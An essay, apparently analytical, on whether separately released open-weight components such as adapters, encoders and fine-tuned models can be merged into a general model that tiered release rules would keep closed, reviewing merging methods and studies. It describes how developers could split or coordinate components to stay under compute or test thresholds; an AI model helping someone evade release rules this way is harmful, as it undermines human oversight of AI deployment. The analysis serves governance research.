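# Reassembling general AI capability from separately released model components

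## What is a model component, and what does a release threshold measure?

The kind of AI model now in wide use consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what the model returns for any input. To train the model, the developer repeatedly runs examples through it, compares the outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights a little. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

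Several proposals for governing AI are less strict about narrow models, which do one task or a few, than about general models, which are competent across a wide range of tasks. A publication rule based on this idea would let anyone publish narrow models and keep general models closed. But people can combine the weights of separately published models. One developer might publish a network that reads images, another a network tuned for chemistry, and a third a network that writes code. Each is narrow, but someone else might combine them into a model that the rule should have kept closed. Whether the combination works depends partly on the engineering and partly on what the rule measures.

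### The parts and the ways of joining them

Many of these components start from a base model, a large network that a developer has pretrained, at great expense, on a broad collection of text or images. Fine-tuning trains the base model a little further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. This produces a new set of weights as large as the original. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the task vector.

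An adapter stores such a change in much less space. The common type is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, sets out in a line of algebra. Take one layer of the base model, a matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input x into Wx. Training leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices instead, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so that the layer now computes

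h = Wx + BAx.

The rank r is small, with a median of 16 in Kliukovkin's census of public adapters. At that rank, with d = k = 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. The adapter file contains only B and A, so it does nothing without a W to add them to. *AdapterHub* (2020), which describes an early website for sharing adapters, warned that an adapter depends on the model behind it and is not compatible with other models.

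A vision encoder turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that another network can take as input. It produces no text itself. An expert module is a sub-network of a "mixture-of-experts" model. In such a model, a router selects which experts process each piece of the input.

A component here is any separately published set of trained weights that someone can join to others, including a whole fine-tuned model. The definition covers only trained weights because only the trained parts matter for reassembly. Some of the literature uses the word more broadly. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts datasets, code and documentation among the components of an AI system.

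Some components plug in. An encoder feeds its vectors to a language model, and an adapter adds its product BA to W. Model merging works differently: it computes one model's weights from those of several, with little or no further training. In the version called task arithmetic, which Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, write out for a base model W₀ and fine-tuned versions W₁, W₂ and so on, the merged weights are

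W = W₀ + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀),

that is, the base plus a weighted sum of task vectors. The person merging picks the λs, and a negative one subtracts a skill. In a 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, listed merging among the techniques that need no new data, and observed that customizing a model typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training one from scratch.

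Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of one or more teacher models without copying their weights, so the student's internal design can be quite different from theirs.

Reassembly, in the sense that matters for a release rule, means joining weights or training a new model on the outputs of published ones. A person can also keep several models separate and pass a job among them while they run, with one reading a document and another writing the code, but that depends on the software around the models and raises separate questions.

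### Tiered release and the case for narrow models

The first reason to keep any weights closed is that nobody can take back a release. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Released models also don't reliably keep their safeguards. Users can remove them by fine-tuning, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users sometimes weaken them by accident with changes that look harmless. But openness also has benefits. People adapt open models to languages and cultures that the developer neglected, and a hospital can run one without sending its records to anybody.

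Tiered release is an attempt to have both. It sets a measured threshold between tiers, and the side a model falls on determines what may be released openly.

The best-known argument for regulating narrow models lightly is Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025). Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that the danger lies in this combination. He calls systems short of that point "Tool AI" and wants the industry to build many of them. He therefore sorts systems into tiers by these three properties. Developers of systems that score high on all three would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The liability would also be joint and several, so any firm in the supply chain could be held liable for all of the harm. A developer could qualify for a "safe harbor" by showing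 that a system is weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre would back these rules with hard limits on computing power, beginning at 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while the system runs.

Aguirre argues that narrow tools would be enough because the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and they need better instruments. Some of the most capable systems are narrow. By his figure, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4. He expects caps on computation to push companies towards smaller and more specialized models.

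The essay rejects any exemption from safety criteria for open-weight models, including narrow ones, and tells assessors to assume that users will remove whatever guardrails they can. It would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if the system were narrow and passive, which concedes that a narrow system can still be dangerous.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose tiers for open-weight release based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than breadth of capability. The rule "narrow open, general closed" combines their focus on publication with the other proposal's focus on breadth, but neither proposal puts it forward in that form. The rule probably appeals because counting what a model can do sounds easier than proving that it is safe.

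In the same essay, Aguirre recommends building capable general systems out of limited components, none of them close to general intelligence by itself, provided that people can monitor and understand how the components work together. This is sensible advice for a developer who controls the assembly, but once the components are public, meeting that condition depends on whoever assembles them.

### What a threshold registers in a single file

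The image encoder in CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, is a model component. It turns a photograph into a vector but cannot write text. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It reports that one version of CLIP ranked fourth in all-time downloads, with 2.1% of the total after a filter for automated traffic.

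A training-compute threshold applies to the number of operations used to train the file. Aguirre calls compute a very imperfect proxy for capability but uses it because people can measure and verify it, and the EU's AI Act also relies on compute criteria. If training the encoder took 10²² operations, which is roughly the right order for the larger versions of CLIP, it used a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁷ cap and passes. The count is the same whether or not a strong open language model is available to receive the encoder's vectors. A developer can also stay under the cap by splitting C operations equally among n parts, because for a large enough n every part falls below the cap even though the total is still C.

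When a release threshold is set in test scores, the assessor asks the model questions, on virology or programming for example, and compares its score with the threshold. The encoder cannot answer questions, so the assessor must record either a zero or that the test does not apply, and the encoder passes the review in both cases. It can take image-recognition tests once someone adds a small classifier, and it may do very well on them, but that score is irrelevant to a rule about dangerous knowledge. If someone joins the encoder to a language model, the combined system can answer the questions, but its score depends partly on how strong the language model is and so measures the pair rather than the encoder alone.

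A rule that separates narrow models from general ones needs to measure breadth of tasks, and that measure is ambiguous for the encoder. The encoder itself only turns images into vectors, but people use those vectors to sort photographs, find near-duplicates, flag explicit pictures and let a chatbot process images. An assessor who counts only what the encoder does will call it narrow, while one who counts its uses may well call it general. A rule would have to specify which to count, and the wording "competent at one task or a few" does not.

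Release thresholds are even harder to apply to adapters. Almost every adapter passes if an assessor counts only the compute spent on the adapter itself, but if the base model's compute is included, every adapter for a large base fails, even one that only makes the model answer in rhyme. Testing has the same problem, because an adapter cannot run without its base, and a test of the two together mostly measures the base. An assessor would want to know the adapter's marginal contribution, which is how much it adds to what people can do with everything already public, but measuring one file in isolation cannot show this.

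### How parts accumulate

Suppose that parts which each pass do combine into a general model. This can happen in three ways, with different legal implications.

A single developer may split a model on purpose so that each piece stays below the threshold. Financial regulators call it structuring when customers break up a large cash deposit to avoid a report. Because the developer designed the pieces to fit together, regulators could discover the plan and hold the developer responsible.

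Several developers may instead coordinate. One might publish an encoder and another an expert module, using a shared technical specification to ensure that the shapes match. The developers still act with intent, but the evidence of it is spread across organizations, perhaps in different countries, and none of them ever needs to hold the complete model.

The parts may also come from unrelated developers who published them for their own reasons, with no plan for anyone to combine them. If the parts happen to fit, a stranger can join them. A ban on deliberate splitting would not cover this case, because none of the developers split anything.

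Researchers already work in this last way. The experiments in *Model Merging* (2026) used 27 public models, all fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B, because merging arbitrary models is not feasible. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) used 958 user-contributed adapters for one of Meta's Llama models, none trained by the researchers.

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. In a February 2026 snapshot, *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found 741,419 recorded links from one model to another that reuses it. That total combines fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and quantized copies (the same weights stored with less precision). *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* refers to hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, and Kliukovkin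 cites an earlier snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories. His own census, of 24 November 2026, covers seven popular base models and lists 8,530 repositories, of which 7,051 hold a valid LoRA. Ten authors account for 32% of that sample, and he did not remove duplicates or successive checkpoints of one training run, so the number of distinct adapters is lower.

Merged models are harder to count. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. Bin Adil and Aamir call merges common and describe a large, active community with its own software. Both can be true on a site this large, but there seems to be no good current total.

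The number of released parts matters less than how many share a base model, and many do, which makes it more likely that parts will fit together by accident. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's 2026 report, gives 151,448 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year. Three quarters of the adapters in Kliukovkin's census also modify the same seven matrices in each block of the network. The median adapter file for a base model with eight billion weights is 160 MiB, so a laptop can store hundreds of them.

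*Audit Before You Merge* (2026), however, found that only six of 80 randomly chosen public adapters would work on the base model the researchers had specified. The sample included 40 adapters for each of two base model families. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base, and another 18% had weights so close to zero that they changed almost nothing. The result limits accidental assembly less than the pass rate suggests, because most of the failures were mismatches rather than defects. An adapter made for version 0.2 of a model still works for people who use version 0.2. Someone who checks the base first has much better odds than someone who picks files at random, though a successful load doesn't show whether two adapters will work together once merged.

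Checking which published parts fit together can be laborious for regulators and hobbyists alike. Hugging Face users can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement that more than 60% of the models on the site document no parent, so an agency would often have to work out which parts fit from the weights.

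## When does combining trained weights produce a broader model?

Task arithmetic, the simplest way to merge fine-tuned models, adds their scaled task vectors to the base model W₀. Some researchers split the scaling into two multipliers:

W = W₀ + λ Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀).

Each αᵢ sets how much one model contributes, and λ scales the whole change.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the base model is (1.0, 2.0). One developer fine-tunes it to (1.4, 2.0), so the task vector is (0.4, 0). Another fine-tunes it to (1.0, 1.5), so the task vector is (0, −0.5). If λ and both αs are 1, the merge is (1.4, 1.5), which keeps both changes in full. If the second developer had instead fine-tuned the base to (0.6, 2.0), that task vector would be (−0.4, 0). The two changes would cancel, and the merge would be the base model again, with neither of the skills that the two fine-tuned models still have.

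Many people average the task vectors instead of adding them, which means setting every αᵢ to 1/n for n models. In the first example the average is (1.2, 1.75), so each change is applied at half strength. With twelve models, each change would be applied at a twelfth of its strength.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, from satellite photographs to traffic signs, and added the task vectors. Merging two at a time kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%, in a single network no larger than one fine-tuned model. Subtracting a task vector from the largest CLIP model cut accuracy on the unwanted task by 45.8 points on average and hardly affected a control task. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, as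 in the first example above, and Ilharco and colleagues suspected that this was why they interfered so little.

Other people's models helped much less. The same team found 427 compatible public versions of T5, Google's text model. For each of four language tasks, they added the most useful version to their own specialist model, which raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Why the parents need a common base

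It isn't obvious that adding weights should work, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) sets out the usual explanation, which concerns the loss, the number that training reduces. Two models have "linear mode connectivity" if the loss along a straight line between their weights never rises much above that of the worse model. A blend of the two should then still work. Fine-tuned versions of one base usually have this property because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way.

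Song and Zheng also give a bound. If both models sit where the loss is roughly flat, and L limits how sharply it can curve, then

loss at the midpoint − average loss at the two ends ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights. From a flat point the loss can rise by at most L/2 times the square of the distance moved, and the midpoint is half the distance from each end, which gives the 8. Doubling the distance between the parents therefore quadruples the possible damage. The bound assumes a single loss that is flat at both models, whereas two specialists have each minimized the loss on a different task. So it helps explain why short distances are safer, but it can't predict how well a particular merge will score.

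Models fine-tuned from a common base also keep their internal units in the same order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behavior unchanged, so a layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings. Two networks trained from scratch end up with unrelated orderings, and averaging them blends units that have different functions. Models with different starting points therefore need some kind of alignment before averaging.

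None of this fully explains why adding task vectors combines skills. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the internal features of a model with two task vectors added are close to the sum of the features of two models that each have one of the vectors. It is still unclear why a model with summed features should be good at both tasks.

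Even with a common base, two parents can pull a weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such conflicts between as few as two models, and more of them as they added models, up to eleven. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. This barely affects the specialist's own performance.
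2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the upward changes and the downward changes, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that go in the chosen direction.

Suppose three models change one weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5. A plain average gives about +0.07, so the changes nearly cancel out. TIES compares the positive total of 0.7 with the negative total of 0.5, chooses the positive direction, and averages the first two changes to get +0.35. It resolves the conflict by discarding the third model's change at that weight.

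TIES improved on task arithmetic but still scored well below the specialists. On the larger T5 model, the specialists averaged 88.8, TIES 76.9 and task arithmetic 73.3. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, so most of the loss came from merging rather than from fitting several skills into one network.

### Searching for a recipe

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, merged three public fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, one for Japanese and two for mathematics in English. The merged model did well on a test of 250 school mathematics problems in Japanese, while all three original models did badly. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the working was in Japanese.

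They merged the models with TIES plus DARE, which drops a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Each parent has two settings, how much of its task vector to keep and how heavily to weight it. An evolutionary algorithm searched for good values of these six numbers by testing the merges from a batch of settings, then drawing the next batch from around the best. The search ran for 1,000 trials, each scored on 1,069 other translated problems. A second technique leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a sequence of layers from two models to pass the text through.

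| Model | Japanese mathematics (% correct) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics parent 1 | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics parent 2 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, default settings | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| TIES with DARE, default settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Evolved merge | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved merge plus layer stacking | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Best fine-tune of a parent on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |

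Every merge in the table combines the same three models, but the scores range from 4.4 to 55.2. An assessor who tried only one standard recipe and got 4.4 might have concluded that the three models were harmless together. With eight irrelevant models in the pool, including a German one and a biomedical one, a slightly modified version of the search still scored 40.8, down from 50.0. People unconnected to the models' developers can also run the search, since it requires only published weights and a set of problems with known answers. Widely used merging software now includes it, and newer work such as *EvoGM* (2026) continues this approach.

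The merge that raised the score from 30.0 to 52.0 mostly joined two abilities that already existed, and it added less new mathematical ability than the jump suggests. The first mathematics parent solves 83.2% of such problems in English. Akiba and colleagues also examined a larger merge made by layer stacking, and found that its mathematics parent had already reasoned correctly through some of the newly solved problems, but in English. A threshold based on breadth would still have to count the gain, because the merged model can do a job that none of its parents did well.

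### Merging whatever is public

Akiba and colleagues chose models to merge that suited the task. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged models chosen at random. They used two models from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each with three to eight billion weights. For each, they collected twelve public fine-tuned versions, including ones for Italian, finance, home automation and evaluating offers on the television program *Shark Tank*. They merged random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, with fifteen subsets of each size, and then merged all twelve. They scored the merged models on sixteen standard benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and general or medical knowledge.

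Task arithmetic and TIES, two of the six methods, work as described above. Model Stock blends the average of the fine-tuned models with the base, and gives the base more weight when the fine-tuned models differ more. The other three methods break the changes in each layer into separate directions. TSV-Merge keeps each model's strongest directions and makes them perpendicular to those of the other models. Iso-C gives every direction in the combined change equal strength. Subspace Boosting, an add-on to other methods, strengthens the weak directions. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to the base model, in percentage points.

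| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, helped reliably. It beat the base model in about half of the two-model merges and in every merge of six or more, though usually by less than one point. Subspace Boosting matched it at twelve models, but Hitit and colleagues attribute that result to the task arithmetic it builds on. On three of the four language models, task arithmetic also overtook the best single fine-tuned version. On the larger Llama, where one fine-tuned version was unusually strong,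 no merge of four or more models matched that version.

These gains are much smaller than those of Ilharco and Akiba, partly because the fine-tuned models being merged were generally weak on these tests. Only a quarter of them beat their own base model, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it. In Ilharco, by contrast, fine-tuning had raised the largest CLIP model's score on the specialists' tasks from 64.8% to 94.0%, so a merge had large gains to preserve. The benchmarks here were also general and didn't measure specialized skills such as running a smart home, so a merged model could be broader despite a small average gain.

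Averaging also weakened the merges. The software divided the combined change by the number of models, and the task vectors were again close to perpendicular. The average of twelve perpendicular task vectors of equal length is only 1/√12, or about 29%, as long as each of them, and each model's contribution shrinks to a twelfth. The merged model therefore stays close to the base, so it avoids much harm but gains little. Changing λ anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9 made almost no difference. When Hitit and colleagues switched the averaging off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

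They also ran a curated test on the Qwen3 models, using three medical and three mathematical fine-tunes of each. Merging all six worked nearly as well in each field as merging only that field's three, and they conclude that clearly separated specialties interfere very little. That seems right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared merges with other merges rather than with the individual specialists. If averaging kept all of these merges near the base model, we would expect similar scores anyway.

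Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for curated merging in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* They ran 384 merges on Google's PaLM-2 models, which ranged from one to 64 billion weights. They trained a specialist for each of eight kinds of language task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, and merged up to eight at a time. Larger models merged more easily, as did specialists made from a base that had already learned to follow instructions. They also tested the merges on four kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on. On these, a merge of eight specialists made from a large, instruction-following base often did better than one model trained on all eight original kinds of task.

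Merging can therefore produce a model with broader abilities than its specialists have between them, at least under these conditions. But one team trained all the specialists, using the same recipe and a different task for each, from a model whose weights Google never published. That is much more like one developer deliberately splitting a model, or several developers coordinating, than someone merging models they found on Hugging Face. The choice of merging method made little difference at the largest model sizes.

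### When merging fails, and what predicts it

Some combinations fail badly. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, call this "merging collapse" and measure it by how much of a specialist model's score on its own task is lost in the merge. They fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on eight language tasks, then merged each base model's eight specialists using five methods. With plain averaging on the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, accuracy at judging sentiment fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy on WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what a pronoun refers to, fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, far worse than guessing.

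Another experiment merged public adapters for Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group kept every task within 10% of its original score.

The same tasks tended to collapse whichever of the five methods Cao and colleagues used. In their statistical tests, the task had a highly significant effect on the loss (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶ for the eight language tasks), while the method had no significant effect (p = 0.575). They conclude that incompatible tasks cause collapse and that better methods won't prevent it. That conclusion is too strong for their data, in which DARE did far worse than the other methods on several models. On the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5, its average loss was 62.6%, against 17.4% for plain averaging. A bad method can therefore increase the loss, even though none of the five rescued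 the worst tasks.

Conflicts between weights, which TIES tries to resolve, were poor predictors of failure. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the specialists built on the smallest Qwen2.5 and compared the losses with four measures of conflict, including how often two task vectors disagree in sign. None correlated significantly with the loss. The distance between the models' hidden states, the vectors a network computes on the way to its answer, did predict the loss significantly for four of the five methods, all but DARE. The similarity of two parents' weight changes does not determine how similarly they process a sentence.

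A short proof suggests why the distance matters. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two parents, averaged over inputs. By the triangle inequality, any merging method must produce a model at least Δ/2 away from one of those two parents, so its squared error relative to that parent is at least Δ²/4. This sets a minimum on how far the hidden states must move, but not on how much accuracy is lost, since a model can reach the right answer from different hidden states.

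The distance also takes little compute to measure. Cao and colleagues ran each model on five inputs from each task and compared the last layer. In one group of adapters where a task had lost 70.8% of its score, they used the measure to swap that task for a more compatible one. The worst loss fell to 17.8% with one replacement and 19.1% with another. A regulator could use the same check to find published models that are likely to combine well, but so could anyone trying to assemble a general model. The failure rate of random groups is therefore a poor guide to what a careful person could build from the same collection.

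### What a little training adds

Most merging methods use a small set of extra examples to choose the coefficients, the αs and λ in the formula. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, used the same examples to train the merged model's weights directly. Training can move the weights in any direction, while changing the coefficients can only produce the base plus some mixture of the existing task vectors.

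On nine image tasks with a small CLIP model, training the merged models raised their accuracy by 9 to 20 points. This worked better than using the best merging coefficients Yang and colleagues could find, even with only one example per class. Coefficient search did better only in a smaller test with two tasks and very few examples, where training overfit.

They also trained the original CLIP models on the same examples, without any of the specialists. On the image tasks, this beat three of the four merging methods, even when those methods used tuned coefficients. Training from a merged model worked better still, so the specialists contributed something, and a merged model can also be a starting point for distillation. But for someone who already has the base model and some labeled examples, the published specialists add less than the merged model's score suggests.

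## How much can be built by stacking low-rank adapters?

Someone who merges whole fine-tuned models may have to download many gigabytes for each one. A rank-16 adapter is only 0.78% as large as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that it changes, so it is easy to collect many for one base model and try them in different combinations. With a fixed scaling factor s, an adapter's two thin matrices B and A change a weight matrix W to

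W′ = W + sBA.

The product BA has the same shape as W, so anyone can add it to W permanently and run the result as an ordinary model.

### Adding, weighting and selecting

The simplest way to use two adapters is to add both changes:

W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂.

Some merging methods add the thin matrices first and multiply afterwards. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives a different result from adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Expanding (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) gives those two products plus B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody trained.

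Even proper addition becomes unreliable with several adapters. In *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for groups of three to six tasks on two small language models, then compared fourteen existing ways of merging each group into one set of weights. Task arithmetic averaged 0.46 out of a perfect score of 1, and the best of the fourteen averaged 0.68. Their method, READ, reached 0.77. It freezes the adapters and trains a small matrix of connections between them, and adding a sixth adapter requires only 21,504 new parameters. But that training uses examples from every task so far, which someone collecting strangers' adapters would rarely have.

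People can also give each adapter a coefficient and tune the coefficients on a few examples of the target task. *LoraHub* (2023) uses one coefficient per adapter, tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best. *AdaMerging* tunes its coefficients by gradient descent, and one version has a separate coefficient for each adapter in every weight matrix.

Selection keeps the adapters separate, and a router picks one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Arrow does this without any training, by comparing the model's internal vector for the token with the directions that each adapter acts on. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, trained a router that always applies one adapter at full strength, because adapters are trained at full strength and behave differently when scaled down. They used five adapters, for mathematics, commonsense reasoning, medicine,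 reading comprehension and grammar. On a Llama model with three billion weights, the adapters averaged 72.7% when each was used on its own task. The router scored 72.1%, and LoraHub's fixed mixture scored 67.8%.

Molavi and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a small classifier that picks one adapter for the whole prompt based on its content, which scored 72.8%. The router did better only when a prompt combined a mathematics problem with a reading question, scoring 66.0% against the classifier's 62.8%. So one base model with a set of adapters and a simple classifier to choose between them can do several separate tasks about as well as several specialist models.

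### Recycling strangers' adapters

In all of these experiments the researchers had trained the adapters themselves. Haokun Liu, Gyung Hyun Je and colleagues instead used public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. They had 958 adapters left after removing files with no license information, unusual features or corrupted weights. They tested on 62 tasks, including science questions and open-ended writing, and used 100 labeled examples of each, 80 for training and 20 for checking. Most methods merged 30 adapters at a time.

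Anyone who has 100 examples can also train a new adapter on them, but earlier work often didn't compare merging with this option. Liu and colleagues trained a new adapter for each task and ran every merging method with and without it. The base model alone averaged 46.7%, and the new adapters alone averaged 65.7%.

| Method | Public adapters only (%) | Public adapters plus the new one (%) |
|---|---|---|
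| TIES | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Arrow | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| Simple average | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| LoraHub | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| AdaMerging | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| The team's own method | 65.2 | 67.5 |

Merging with tuned coefficients clearly improved on the base model, but the best result was only 1.8 points above the new adapter. Another method, π-Tuning, scored 66.8% in both columns, but it trains a fresh adapter as part of the merge.

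Liu and colleagues then kept the new adapter and replaced the values in the 30 public ones with random numbers of similar size. The merge still scored 67.2%, so what the public adapters had learned accounted for very little of the gain. The team suspects the extra adapters act as a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting its few examples too closely. That can be only part of the explanation, because the standard regularizers they tried, such as dropout, reached at most 65.9%.

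In a control experiment, merging adapters did help when they were relevant to the task. Liu and colleagues replaced the public pool with the 62 adapters they had trained for their own tasks, and merged each task's adapter with the ones from other tasks that scored best on it. These merges consistently beat those made with public adapters. When the team left out the five most helpful adapters, then ten, fifteen and twenty, the benefit shrank to about the same level as with random numbers. Few adapters were close enough to a given task to help, and the public pool seldom included one.

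A developer who splits a model on purpose can ensure that the adapters are relevant to each other. For accidental assembly, the study is fairly strong evidence that a large number of adapters adds little by itself. It doesn't show how broad a merged model could become, because Liu and colleagues tuned a separate merge for each task and never tried to make one model do all 62 tasks.

### Tasks that need two skills at once

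Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether two adapters together can solve problems that need the skills of both. They trained one adapter on mathematics and another on code, both for an early Llama model with seven billion weights. They tested the model on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, such as pies cut into 425,558 pieces. The model had to work out each problem and write a short Python program that would calculate the answer when run.

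The base model solved 5.9% of the problems. The code adapter raised this to 8.0%, the mathematics adapter to 14.2%, and the two together to 21.1%. A single adapter trained on both datasets reached 18.8%. To combine the two adapters, the team tuned a pair of coefficients for each layer on a small sample of the two training sets. Giving both adapters equal weight worked much less well.

They argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither adapter could, because the adapters' separate gains of 2.1 and 8.3 points would bring the total to only 16.3%. This assumes that each adapter still solves everything the base model solved. If not, the two adapters could together have solved up to 22.2% of the problems, and the argument fails. Some of the extra problems probably did need both skills, but the scores alone don't prove it.

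*LatentSkill* (2026) reports a smaller gain of this kind for an AI agent doing simulated household chores. Combining a "look" adapter with a "pick" adapter raised the agent's successes from 21 to 25 out of 31 attempts, but only when the merge avoided double-counting what the two adapters had in common. Simply adding them gave 20 successes, fewer than the "look" adapter alone.

Nobody has shown the same effect with many adapters. Prabhakar and colleagues combined three in a test of differently formatted prompts, and every merge did worse than one adapter trained on all the data. *LoRA Soups* was one of the fourteen methods Li and colleagues included, and its mean score was 0.50, about the same as for plain averaging.

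The clearest negative result comes from a position paper by Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness*. They trained one adapter on invented facts about who is married to whom, and another on where the spouses live. They then combined the adapters and asked where a person's spouse lives, which requires a fact from each. Six models with 3 to 70 billion weights answered fewer than 10% of these questions correctly.

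Chen and colleagues also prove, for a very simplified one-layer network, that adding two such adapters can't chain the facts. Each adapter responds to its own kind of question. A question that contains both relations partly triggers both adapters, and the network returns a mixture of the two stored answers instead of looking up one and then the other.

Accuracy rose to between 73% and 95% when both adapters had also been trained on worked examples of the two-step reasoning that involved different, made-up people. When only one adapter had been trained on the examples, accuracy stayed between 9% and 35%. Two developers who planned the combination could train both adapters on the same examples, but developers working independently would do so only by luck.

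These findings conflict less with *LoRA Soups* than they first appear to. Mathematical reasoning and programming are general procedures that the base model already had at least some grasp of, whereas the invented facts existed only in the two adapters. Chen and colleagues add that GSM-Hard changes the numbers in familiar problems but keeps their form. When they combined adapters trained on easier problems and tested them on longer ones, the score of a mathematics model with seven billion weights fell from 68% to 34% or less.

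### Large gains from very small adapters

An adapter can be far smaller than the usual rank-16 file. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduce TinyLoRA, which changes a matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. Anyone who has the base model and can regenerate the random matrices needs only these numbers from the developer.

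These numbers were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers.

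The 76% starting point makes the method look more effective than it is. In other results from the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raises that only to 91.8%. The gains on harder material are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196, while training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

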